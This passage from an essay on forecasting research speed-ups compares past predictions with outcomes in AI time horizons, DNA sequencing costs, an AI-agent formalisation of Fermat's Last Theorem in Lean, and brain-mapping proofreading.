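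### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged this forecast much too conservative, after Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon of a working week reported in November matches the forecast's 80th percentile, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

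A forecast about reasoning without a written chain of thought was less accurate. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that the time horizon for this reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was plausible, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI soon takes over AI research, predicted that models would score 85% on a standard programming benchmark by the end of August. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion put the actual score at 75%. Another pointed out that the scenario's fastest curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end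 of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August.

More than a year after *AI 2027* was published, observers still disagree about whether its timeline was too fast, because they measure different things. Mowshowitz thinks the rate of progress at Anthropic doubled several months earlier than the scenario predicted. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the length of real research tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right if AI speeds up research considerably while people still divide the work into short tasks and check the results.

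These few cases suggest at most a rough pattern. The two forecasts from 2026 underestimated performance on tasks that a computer can check, while *AI 2027*, by Naam's measure, predicted too early a date for AI to do long, messy work without help. An interpretability method that AI invents by training on checkable prediction tasks could arrive around 2028, near the early end of the table. One that depends on human judgement about which explanations matter is more likely to arrive in 2030 or later. In both cases, researchers still have to adopt the method before the switch date, and how much it speeds up their work is a separate question.

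## Estimating the size of the change: DNA sequencing

DNA sequencing is a well-documented case of a very large speed-up. In the 1980s, planners began publishing forecasts for the first human genome. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) later tracked its laboratories' sequencing costs for two decades, during which the method changed.

A DNA molecule carries information in the order of its bases, which are chemical units of four kinds, abbreviated A, T, G and C. Sequencing means finding that order. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, counting one copy of each chromosome.

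### What the planners expected

An early estimate from the University of California, made in 1984 and 1985, was that sequencing the human genome would cost about $100 million and take 10 to 20 years. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that workshops in 1985 and 1986 raised the expected labour from hundreds of person-years to tens of thousands. In 1988 the National Research Council proposed spending $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion in total.

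The Human Genome Project adopted that budget. Its first five-year plan, the NIH and Department of Energy's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), put the cost of sequencing at $2 to $5 per finished base, which implied $6 billion to $15 billion for the whole genome. One person with one machine could produce about 2,000 finished bases a day from DNA that was ready to sequence. At that rate, one person would have needed about 6,000 working years to sequence the genome.

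The standard method made copies of a DNA fragment that stopped at different bases. An electric field then pulled the copies through a slab of gel. Shorter copies moved faster, so their order of arrival gave the order of the bases. Each fragment yielded only a few hundred bases, and software had to join overlapping fragments into longer stretches.

The planners decided to map the genome first and wait until the cost fell well below 50 cents a base before sequencing even one whole chromosome. They doubted that improving slab gels would lower the cost that far, so they also encouraged new approaches, including mass spectrometry, scanning microscopes and gels in thin tubes called capillaries. *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* (Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand) reports that capillary machines eventually produced the vast majority of the project's data, more cheaply and at higher quality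 than slab gels.

### How the plans changed

By 1993 the leaders of the two agencies' programmes thought the price target was achievable but the pace was too slow. In *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, Collins and Galas asked for $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone so that the project could finish by 2005. Their target for 1998 was 50 million bases a year. At that rate the whole genome would take 60 years, so they were counting on exponential growth.

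In October 1998, eight years into the Human Genome Project, laboratories had completed about 6% of the sequence. At that average pace, the rest would have taken another 125 years. The project's new plan moved the finish date up two years, to the end of 2003. In its sequencing goals, NHGRI argued that capacity had to grow only two- to threefold and that the necessary technology was available.

Advisers to the Department of Energy were more cautious about cost. Their targets for the department's own sequencing centre fell from 50 cents a base in 1999 to 20 cents in 2003, according to the department's *DOE BERAC Advisory Subcommittee Meetings to Define 5-Year Goals*. The department's *Research Goals* reports that by November 2002 the project was producing finished sequence for less than 9 cents a base.

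| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–85, whole project | $100 million, 10–20 years | $2.7 billion, 13 years |
| 1988 and 1990, whole project | $3 billion, 15 years | $2.7 billion, 13 years |
| 1998, working draft | End of 2001 | June 2000 |
| 1998, finished sequence | End of 2003 | April 2003 |
| 1998, cost and yearly output | 25 cents a base, 500 million bases | Under 9 cents, over 1,400 million bases (November 2002) |

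The $2.7 billion covers only US spending, and it also paid for maps, other species' genomes and new technology. NHGRI estimates that the human sequence itself cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

The 15-year forecast was close because the planners calculated what price would make the project affordable, paid for research to reach it, and put off most of the sequencing until they were near it. They did not extrapolate from the work completed by then. The forecast still depended on large improvements that nobody could guarantee, and on funding, which fell short of the plan in 1993.

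### A disputed change of strategy

The public project sequenced the genome clone by clone. Researchers used bacteria to copy pieces of the genome 40,000 to 400,000 bases long, mapped where each piece belonged, broke it into small fragments, sequenced those and reassembled the piece. In the rival strategy, the whole-genome shotgun, researchers broke up the entire genome at once and used software to reassemble it without a map.

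In *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun* (1997), Philip Green argued that any replacement for the current approach should be at least as likely to succeed and offer a significant advantage, such as lower cost. He thought the shotgun failed on both counts. A year later the geneticist Craig Venter became president of Celera, a new company that planned to use the shotgun method. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, Francis Collins, who led the public project, changed its scientific and organisational strategy in response.

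Powledge reports in *Shotgun sequencing comes of age* that the whole-genome shotgun soon became a conventional method. The publicly funded mouse project used it to produce a draft better than the first human one. Green may still have been right about the risk in 1997, when nobody had tried the strategy on a genome that large. But a forecaster who expected this expert judgement to hold would have been wrong within a few years.

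### The change of method in 2008

Capillary machines still read one fragment per tube. The "second-generation" machines that followed copied huge numbers of fragments side by side and recorded each base as it joined the copy. Their reads were mostly 75 to 150 bases long, compared with 500 to 600 for capillary machines, so NHGRI assumes that they have to read each base 30 times on average instead of 6. Researchers could also line up the short reads against the human sequence they already had, which is much easier than assembling a genome without one.

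These machines appeared around 2006 and 2007, and NHGRI's cost series switches to them in January 2008.

| Date | Cost per human genome | Times cheaper than in October 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | – |
| October 2007 | $7.15 million | 1 |
| January 2008 | $3.06 million | 2.3 |
| October 2008 | $343,000 | 21 |
| October 2009 | $70,300 | 102 |
| January 2012 | $7,670 | 932 |
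| October 2015 | $1,245 | 5,700 |
| May 2022 | $525 | 13,600 |

With a fixed budget, work that costs 21 times less can go 21 times faster, so the last column is also a rough estimate of the speed-up. The speed-up from a method change can vary over time. Here it was about 2 in the first quarter, less than many ordinary improvements achieve over a few years, and about 100 after two years. A forecaster who measured *k* in early 2008 and held it constant would have badly underestimated the change.

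The costs are estimates for a standard genome rather than what real projects spent. The estimate for October 2005 is $13.8 million, but the dog genome, which had recently been published and is similar in size to the human one, had cost about $30 million over several years. The product also changed, because the later estimates assume that a reference genome already exists, so part of the speed-up came from work that people had done with the old method.

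### Whether the earlier trend would have predicted it

Suppose a forecaster in October 2007 had fitted the two standard laws to the previous six years of data. The cost of reading a million bases had fallen from $5,292 to $397, or about 35% a year. The cumulative output recorded by laboratories had grown 35-fold, so under Wright's law the cost had fallen about 40% with each doubling of cumulative output. The table compares the resulting forecasts with the actual costs. It shows two forecasts from Wright's law, the first assuming that output stayed at its late-2007 level and the second using the actual later output.

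| Cost per million bases | Actual | Time trend | Wright's law, steady output | Wright's law, true output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | $3.81 | $259 | $344 | $110 |
| October 2010 | $0.32 | $111 | $276 | $6.30 |
| October 2012 | $0.07 | $47 | $233 | $2.00 |
| October 2015 | $0.014 | $13 | $191 | $0.75 |

All three forecasts fail in the first year. By 2012 the time-trend forecast is too high by a factor of more than 600, or about 130 for a whole genome, which needs five times as much reading with the new machines.

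The forecast would have been off by a factor of 130, far more than the forecaster would have expected from the usual error formula. The six yearly changes had been fairly regular, with a *K* of about 0.18, so the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 1.7 after five years. Quadrupling the variance to allow for the problems Farmer and Lafond found in their hindcasts raises this to a factor of about 3.

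Wright's law does better when given the true output, but nobody in 2007 could have known that cumulative output would grow 1,400-fold in five years. It grew that much largely because sequencing had become cheap. A forecaster who expected laboratories to keep producing at the same rate would have done worse with Wright's law than with the time trend.

Extrapolating after the jump would have caused the opposite error. From September 2001 to October 2015, the cost per genome fell by an average of 55% a year. Farmer and Lafond estimate a similar rate, 57%, from their own sequencing data. Extending the 55% trend from October 2015 would have given a forecast of about $6.50 per genome in May 2022. The actual cost was 80 times higher, because the yearly fall had slowed to about 12%.

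People who knew the research had better evidence than the cost series provided. *Plan Highlights*, a summary of the 1998 plan, mentions novel sequencing technologies that might take 5 to 10 years to develop. The Department of Energy's advisers wanted to fund new methods only if they promised to be 20 to 100 times better than current ones, and did not expect any to contribute before 2005. Together, these suggest a 20- to 100-fold improvement between about 2005 and 2008. The new machines took over in January 2008 and passed both the 20-fold and 100-fold thresholds within two years.

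This was partly luck. The 20- to 100-fold figure was a condition for funding, and nobody attached a probability to it. The advisers' list of candidates included mass spectrometry, which did not take over, and omitted sequencing by synthesis, the method that did. A forecaster who expected each promising candidate in turn to take over would have predicted several changes that never happened. Even so, a list of methods in development, with rough dates and the improvement each might bring, would have been more useful in 2007 than any curve fitted to past costs.

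### Three dates for the same genome

The genome has at least three completion dates, depending on the standard.

| Standard | What it required | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Working draft | About 90% of the genome at 99.9% accuracy, with gaps | June 2000 |
| "Finished" sequence | Over 95% of the gene-containing part at 99.99% accuracy | April 2003 |
| Gapless sequence | Every base, from one end of each chromosome to the other | Well over a decade later |

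A forecast that the human genome would be sequenced in 2005 was five years too late for the draft, two years too late for the finished sequence, and more than ten years too early for the gapless sequence.

The 1998 plan defined the finished genome as the portion that laboratories could reliably copy in bacteria and sequence with the technology of the time. This excluded some highly repetitive regions, including the centromeres, the narrow points where the two copies of a dividing chromosome join. By that definition the project did very well, finishing 99% of the gene-containing part, but the sequence it declared complete covered only about 92% of the whole genome.

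The fall in costs after 2008 did little to close the remaining gaps. A read of 150 bases from a long repetitive region may fit equally well in many places, and buying more reads of the same length doesn't show which place is right. Researchers needed machines that could read much longer stretches. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say that these machines matured around the time the cost of an ordinary genome reached $1,000, and that the data they produced cost more than short reads. A forecaster who used the price of short reads to predict when the genome would be completed without gaps would have been tracking the wrong method.

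### What stayed slow

Finishing a genome took longer than reading it even during the original project. Laboratories produced the draft in 15 months for about $300 million. Closing gaps and resolving errors then took nearly three years and another $150 million, because people had to do much more of the work. In 2006 a draft cost about $14 million, and NHGRI estimates that a finished version would have cost $20 million to $25 million. Most laboratories later avoided this expense by comparing unfinished drafts with the existing reference sequence, which was enough for most purposes.

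Interpretation remained slower still. NHGRI's cost series excludes the cost of assembling the reads, identifying differences between people and working out what those differences mean. Researchers have found strong statistical links between more than 70,000 genetic variants and human traits, but Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand say that scientists still understand little about most of the known ways genes influence health.

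By Amdahl's law, a project that spent 5% of its budget on interpretation in 2007 could become at most 20 times cheaper, however cheap sequencing became. Interpretability research is similarly divided: locating a circuit is mostly repeated measurement, like sequencing, while explaining it is closer to working out what a gene does. Sequencing's hundredfold gain in two years is therefore a plausible upper estimate for locating circuits, but weak evidence about explaining them.

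## Estimating the size of the change: the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Formalising a proof takes expert reasoning at nearly every step, so it resembles explaining a circuit more closely than sequencing does. The new method in this case was AI.

Formalisation means rewriting a mathematical proof in a programming language so that a computer can check every step. A textbook author can state without proof that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is even, but an author using the language Lean has to prove that one of the two numbers is even and that any multiple of an even number is even, using only facts that Lean has already accepted. Lean rejects any step that does not follow. An author who lacks a proof can write the placeholder "sorry" in its place and build on the statement in the meantime. Most projects start from Mathlib, a community library of formal mathematics, and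 their authors have to write whatever they need that it lacks.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which Wiles spent a year repairing, eventually with Richard Taylor. The proof supposes that a counterexample exists and builds a special curve from it. Barry Mazur's work rules out an awkward exception. Wiles and Taylor showed that the curve corresponds to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function, and Kenneth Ribet showed that this form would have to belong to a family with no members, so the counterexample can't exist.

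### A plan for part of the proof

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, proposed in 2023 to formalise part of this argument. The full proof takes 2,000 to 3,000 pages, while formalisation projects at the time covered a few hundred at most. Buzzard therefore promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. That was roughly equivalent to formalising the 150 pages by Wiles and Taylor without the literature they cite, though he chose a more modern route. The British research funder EPSRC gave him £1 million for five years from October 2024, and Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem* gives September 2029 as the end date.

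Buzzard considered early on that AI might change the plan. In *On the ingredients for Fermat*, Buzzard (2024) mentions "very intelligent people" who thought that within five years a machine might turn some of the hardest older papers into Lean code that mostly worked. He was sceptical and called this a complete unknown. He expected one central theorem alone to take several years.

### Two earlier warnings

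In September 2025 the start-up Math, Inc. announced a formal proof of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number and bounds the error. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, said the company hoped to make formalisation much faster. The proof was about 25,000 lines long, and the company's staff had to give its AI system, Gauss, some mathematical help.

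The second warning was stronger. The sphere-packing problem is to find how densely identical spheres can fill a space, and Maryna Viazovska solved it for eight dimensions in 2016. In March 2024 Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan began to formalise the solution. They and several colleagues wrote about 20,000 lines of Lean and a blueprint, a detailed plan that breaks a proof into small statements. In February 2026 Gauss proved everything that remained in five days. The team had expected this to take another six months, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*. Gauss then formalised the 24-dimensional case from the published paper in two weeks.

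The speed surprised even the people who ran Gauss. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* reports that Hariharan's team had set aside part of the project for an undergraduate's thesis. But Gauss had relied heavily on the team's work. In *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) say that it used their code and blueprint directly, and that generating the proof was easier than cleaning it up afterwards, which cut it from 80,000 lines to 60,000.

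### The forecast of April 2026

In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, a talk at a workshop in Exeter on 8 April 2026, Buzzard (2026) said he was still confident of reaching the 1980s results by 2029 but could not see a path to the full proof by then.

Buzzard also presented the evidence on the other side. A group at Meta had just formalised a 700-page textbook in a week, using 13,000 AI agents, for $100,000. At that pace, formalising the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take three to four weeks. Buzzard joked that he could spend the grant on a round-the-world cruise, come back in 2028, formalise everything in a week with the tools then available, and claim victory.

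He objected that companies had chosen their targets carefully. In every AI success so far, the definitions were either already in Mathlib or easy to write. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem requires objects that Mathlib lacked, such as Shimura varieties, and adding them would take careful planning. For comparison, Mathlib's definition of a Riemannian manifold, a standard object in geometry, took many months of thought, experiment and review.

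In February, Buzzard had asked in *Discussion for Autoformalization*, a thread opened by Hariharan (2026), whether Gauss had made any of the key definitions for sphere packing. Chris Birkbeck, a member of the team, thought people had made all of them. Gauss had added 161 definitions, but most were basic. Buzzard also asked an AI to define Hilbert modular forms, which his own project needed. The first attempt was wrong, the second less wrong and the third nearly right, but by then he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself. Even Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that Lean still lacked the building blocks for many areas.

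Buzzard then set two challenges for anyone who thought AI would soon formalise all of Fermat. One was to formalise Mazur's theorem, whose proof is a 150-page paper from 1977. The other was to define certain moduli spaces, which are geometric objects in which each point represents another geometric object. He said every known proof of Fermat needs both. He expected AI to improve but did not know when, and noted that optimists would predict a full proof within a year.

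### Eleven days in August

The optimists were right, with eight months to spare. On 7 August a small team at Anthropic set Claude agents to work on formalizing the whole theorem, and the agents finished at 10 pm on 17 August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other mathematics, though they occasionally commented on priorities, for instance that one object "sounds high priority".

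Dozens of agents proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,511. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and produced about six billion output tokens. The agents used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress at first, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, adds that they duplicated one another's work. The agents succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built by members of the group and two collaborators. Prove2Me keeps every statement in a shared graph that records which statements depend on which. The work went roughly like this:

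1. An agent posts a statement that the proof needs, and other agents usually check that it is true as written.
2. An agent proves it, often by relying on simpler statements that still need proofs of their own.
3. Lean checks the proof on the assumption that those simpler statements hold. Once they all have proofs too, the platform marks the original statement as proved.

An agent that had forgotten the earlier work could look up what was still open, and many agents could work at once without repeating each other. Each statement also had a description in plain language, so agents could search for results to reuse. The platform kept statements and proofs in separate files, which let Lean process them faster.

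Checking statements before proving them saved a lot of effort. On the ninth day, agents discovered that a statement in one branch was false as written. They corrected it and finished the branch in less than three hours. On the last day, one reviewing agent passed a false lemma, but another found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* concludes that the platform made the difference, not a better model. That is plausible, but the software that ran the agents was new too. The failed attempts also supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

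The agents overestimated how long their own work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step that one agent had expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes. They had estimated months for Ribet's theorem and finished it by the end of the eleventh day. Perhaps they had learned from human projects how long such work takes. Whatever the reason, asking an AI system how long its work will take is not a reliable way to predict when a method will change.

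### Which assumption failed

Buzzard was right that Fermat needed difficult definitions that Mathlib did not have, but AI became able to write such definitions sooner than he expected. His *Jacobian of a compact Riemann surface (Buzzard challenge)* asked for the construction of an object missing from Mathlib, with 24 linked definitions and statements to fill in. A wrong definition would probably have failed to satisfy the statements. One sign of AI's progress came on 11 June, two months after the talk, when a user named rkirov completed the challenge with several Claude models and some open-source code.

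The standard for a definition was also lower than Buzzard's reasoning implied. He was used to writing definitions for a library, where they have to be general and convenient for everyone, but Claude's only had to work in this one proof. By the fifth day Claude had proved the case of Mazur's theorem that Fermat requires, which is less than the general theorem in Buzzard's first challenge. His second challenge asked for general moduli spaces. Anthropic's list of the objects Claude built includes modular curves, a simple kind of moduli space, but not the general spaces. Claude could therefore prove Fermat without fully meeting either challenge.

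A forecaster could also have followed the size of the largest AI formalisations:

| Date | Result | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | A result of de Bruijn | 3,500 |
| September 2025 | Strong prime number theorem | 25,000 |
| February 2026 | Sphere packing, 8 and 24 dimensions | About 200,000 |
| August 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million |

The first three entries, all listed by Math, Inc., imply that the line count doubled about every six weeks. Extending that rate gives about 4 million lines by August 2026, a third of the actual figure. Meta's textbook took 130,000 lines for 700 pages, so a forecaster might have expected 3,000 pages of Fermat to take about 560,000. The trend would have reached that size around the time of Buzzard's talk.

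This forecast would have been nearly right partly by luck. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 23 times as many lines as estimated from the textbook, and three projects are very few to draw a trend through, especially when companies chose them expecting success. Line counts also don't measure difficulty, which was the basis of Buzzard's objection. Still, the size trend and the sphere-packing result were good reasons to give a full proof by 2029 a substantial probability. Buzzard gave no probability, so we can't say exactly how far off he was. His wording was cautious, and he described the obstacle precisely enough that anyone could check when it had been overcome.

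### How large the speed-up was

Buzzard had five years to formalize part of the proof, and Claude formalized all of it in 11 days, which is at least 166 times faster in calendar time. The formalization of eight-dimensional sphere packing was planned to take six months and took five days, which is about 36 times faster. Both figures compare a planned time with an actual one, and neither includes the time people spent building the AI systems or Mathlib.

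The saving in money was much smaller. The Next Web calculates that six billion output tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price for Fable 5.1, perhaps a quarter of Buzzard's grant. The true cost to Anthropic could be lower, because companies don't pay their own list prices, or higher, because the figure leaves out the text the agents read and the failed runs. The fall in cost was a rough measure of the speed-up in DNA sequencing, but not for Fermat, where much of the gain in calendar time came from running dozens of agents at once, day and night. A team with little money for computing should therefore expect a speed-up far smaller than a factor of 166.

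As in the opening example, the exact size of the speed-up had little effect on the completion date. At the sphere-packing rate, the work would have taken about seven weeks instead of 11 days, and the proof would still have been finished in September 2026. In April, a forecaster who knew the switch would come in August could have predicted the finish to within a few months, even without knowing the size of the speed-up. A forecaster who knew the speed-up but expected the switch in 2029 would have been wrong by about three years.

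### What Claude did not deliver

On his blog, Xena, Buzzard congratulated Anthropic on completing the last of a well-known list of 100 formalisation challenges, a benchmark that had stood for 20 years. In a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by jlebar (2026), he explains that, besides a proof, he promised EPSRC that he would add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and create a document that lets people explore the modern proof. He doubts Anthropic will write such a document, and Claude did not formalise the modern proof. He also says mathematicians learn essentially nothing new from the result, since he was already 99.9% sure the theorem's proof was sound.

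Claude's code is unsuitable for Mathlib in its present form. Anthropic published it without comments because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. It proves the major theorems only in the cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files duplicate one in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files, so the search for reusable results was clearly only partly successful. The code is also hard to maintain. When the team updated Lean and Mathlib, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repairs.

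The task ended in August 2026 if "finished" means only that a correct proof exists, but much of it remains if the term also covers reusable code and a readable account. Under the broader definition, the most visible part of the task went at least 166 times faster, while the rest hardly sped up.

Review is now the main constraint on adding such work to Mathlib. The library had around 3,000 proposed changes waiting in September 2026, more than 600 of them in the active review queue. The Next Web reports that Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI, and that human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor. Mathlib grew to 2.25 million lines in eight and a half years. At that rate, adding Claude's proof would take about 40 years, even without the boilerplate. But nobody would add the code as it stands, and a cleaned-up version would be far shorter.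 People would probably use Claude's files as a guide while writing their own, which would still take expert time.

### How human work fed the result

Claude built on existing work, using Mathlib throughout and following a 1995 exposition of the proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. The opening reduction follows the blueprint from Buzzard's project. Claude also adapted 106 files from that project and from an earlier formalisation of a special case of the theorem, including part of the machinery for Wiles and Taylor's argument.

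Those are 106 files out of more than 60,000, so the proof would probably have arrived in 2026 even if Buzzard had gone on his cruise that April. It would have been much less likely to arrive then if nobody had built Mathlib. General groundwork kept its value after the method changed, while work on particular steps of the proof mattered less. This is relevant to what people should do by hand while they wait for a new method.

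Interpretability has some groundwork of this kind, such as published circuits and shared tools for tracing them. But it has no equivalent of Mathlib, where every result has passed the same check, so anyone can safely build on those results.

### Checking a proof and checking an explanation

The agents could split the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into so many pieces only because Lean checked each one. If each of the 29,511 theorems had a 99.99% chance of being right, with independent errors and no checking, the whole proof would have only about a 5% chance of being free of errors. With Lean, a wrong attempt used some computing time but did not become part of the proof.

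Lean can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed by Lean's developers, that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass in every stable version up to 4.33.1. Claude's proof also passed nanoda, a separate checking program written in another language. To look for cheating, Buzzard had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the hundred or so lines it found and saw only a harmless shortcut for writing proofs.

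People also had to take very little on trust. They needed to confirm that the final line stated Fermat's Last Theorem, and a program compared it with the version in Mathlib. Even if Claude had defined an intermediate object oddly, the final theorem would still have been true, because Lean checked every step leading to it.

Nothing comparable can check the explanation of a circuit. Researchers can't write down in one line what it would mean to have explained a model, and automatic tests of an explanation cover only the inputs that someone thinks to try. A wrong label in the middle of an analysis can therefore go unnoticed and mislead whoever builds on it. The best agent in Khan and colleagues' tests was 79% accurate. If errors were independent, an agent with that accuracy would label all 12 parts of the quotation-mark circuit correctly only about 6% of the time, and no program could reliably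 tell which of its labels were wrong.

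## Estimating the size of the change: mapping the wiring of brains

In brain mapping, software took over the tracing that used to take up researchers' time, and correcting its mistakes became most of the job. The same may happen in interpretability, because it has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically.

A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons, or nerve cells, and the connections between them. To make one, researchers cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and align the images in a stack. They then trace each neuron from slice to slice to find its shape. They also find the synapses, where one neuron signals to another, and record which neuron sends the signal.

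### From tracing to correcting

The first complete brain map, of a worm, took 16 years of manual work, according to *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026). Stephen Plaza, who managed a team that maps fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, says in *My EM Data is Segmented. Now What?* (2019) that tracing a neuron purely by hand takes days, weeks or months.

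Automatic segmentation replaced most of this work. One widely used program starts at a single point in the images and finds the other points that belong to the same cell. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds of mistake these programs make. A split error breaks one neuron into separate pieces, often because a slice is missing or damaged. A merge error joins pieces of different neurons.

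Small mistakes can have large effects. A break at one damaged slice may cut off a long branch with all its synapses. If the software merges two neurons with 1,000 connections each, the map shows a nonexistent cell with 2,000. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that one error affects every circuit the neuron takes part in. People therefore proofread the result by inspecting doubtful places and joining or separating the pieces.

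The best-documented example is FlyWire, a map of a female fruit fly's brain with 139,255 neurons. Its proofreaders made about three million edits. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* puts their work at 33 person-years, shared among 287 researchers and many volunteers. On average, each neuron took about 22 edits and 26 minutes of proofreading. If tracing a neuron by hand takes a working week, it takes about 90 times as much labour as the new method. The ratio would be 19 if hand tracing takes a day per neuron, and about 350 if it takes a month.

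Costs fell by a similar factor. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* estimates that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, a factor of about 165. A hundredfold is therefore a reasonable round figure for the speed-up, though it leaves out the labour of building the software.

### What the forecasts missed

By June 2019, Google's software had segmented a large part of a fly brain containing more than 20,000 neurons. Plaza wrote that some neurons looked perfect while others had major errors, and that even a neuron with no obvious errors was hard to trust without extensive checking. He concluded that a great segmentation was not yet a connectome, though this one was already useful for some purposes, such as measuring the density of synapses in each region.

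Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, give most of the later dates:

| Map | Neurons | Automatic version | Version checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a female fly's brain | 25,000 | By June 2019 | 2020 |
| Whole brain of a female fly | 139,255 | 2019 | October 2024 |
| Brain and nerve cord of a male fly | 166,000 | Not given | September 2026 |

A forecaster who thought in 2019 that the wiring map of the whole female brain was nearly finished would have been wrong by five years. Plaza's judgement still held in 2025, when *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* described automatic reconstructions as exceptionally accurate but still in need of proofreading.

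A 2014 cost analysis estimated that photographing a whole mouse brain could cost less than $100 million, but the total was hard to estimate because better algorithms might make tracing much cheaper. Nine years later, the medical research charity Wellcome estimated the imaging at $200 million to $300 million and the proofreading at $7 billion to $21 billion, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. The 2014 imaging figure was too low by a factor of two or three, which is not bad for a forecast of this kind. But proofreading, which nobody could price in 2014, now looked at least 23 times as expensive as imaging. Adding up only the well-understood stages would have given a precise total that was far too small.

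### The mouse brain

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* says that proofreading a connectome of one might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, and that this step required the most time and money. It recommends a complete mouse connectome as a goal for the following 10 to 15 years. Asimov Press reports Wellcome's estimate that the whole project would take up to 17 years, including about five for imaging. Fitting the proofreading into the other 12 would require more than 8,000 people working full time.

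*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts Wellcome's figures for E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops brain-mapping technology, and finds that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost.

Estimates based on smaller maps vary enormously with the unit of work:

| Basis of the estimate | Person-years for a mouse brain |
|---|---|
| FlyWire's labour, scaled by number of neurons | 17,000 |
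| Wellcome's estimate | 100,000 |
| 3.5 hours per neuron | 136,000 |
| FlyWire's labour, scaled by brain volume | 940,000 |

*Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* gives the figure of 3.5 hours, which comes from a cubic millimetre of human cortex. The first row is probably too low because mouse neurons are much harder to trace than fly neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) reconstructed more than 200,000 cells, but people proofread only some of the neurons. According to E11 Bio (2025), about 1,500 neurons needed over a million manual corrections. That is more than 650 per neuron, about 30 times as many as in the fly.

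Meanwhile, imaging became much faster. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) compares a microscope system from 2020 with one from 2024. With $100 million of microscopes, the older design would photograph a mouse brain in 3.75 years and the newer one, if it runs as projected, in about eight months. But imaging is such a small share of the work that, by Amdahl's law, even making it free would reduce the combined cost of imaging and proofreading by only about 4% on Wellcome's figures.

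### Automating the corrections

Proofreading has since begun to speed up too. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on 40,000 decisions that proofreaders had made while mapping the male fly. In one part of that job, software proposes pairs of pieces that might belong together, and a person accepts or rejects each pair. Only about 200 of every 1,000 proposals are correct. The network picks out about 200 proposals, of which 180 are correct, so a person who checks only those finds 90% of the correct joins with 20% of the effort. To find the last 20, the person would have to check the other 800 proposals.

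Huang and colleagues also ran the network unsupervised on a million loose fragments that nobody would otherwise have examined. It attached 200,000 of them, with an expected error rate below 3%, work that would have taken a person four years. This raised the map's completeness, the share of synapses that join two identified neurons, by only 1.3 percentage points. Mappers use measures like this because they cannot verify every piece at this scale.

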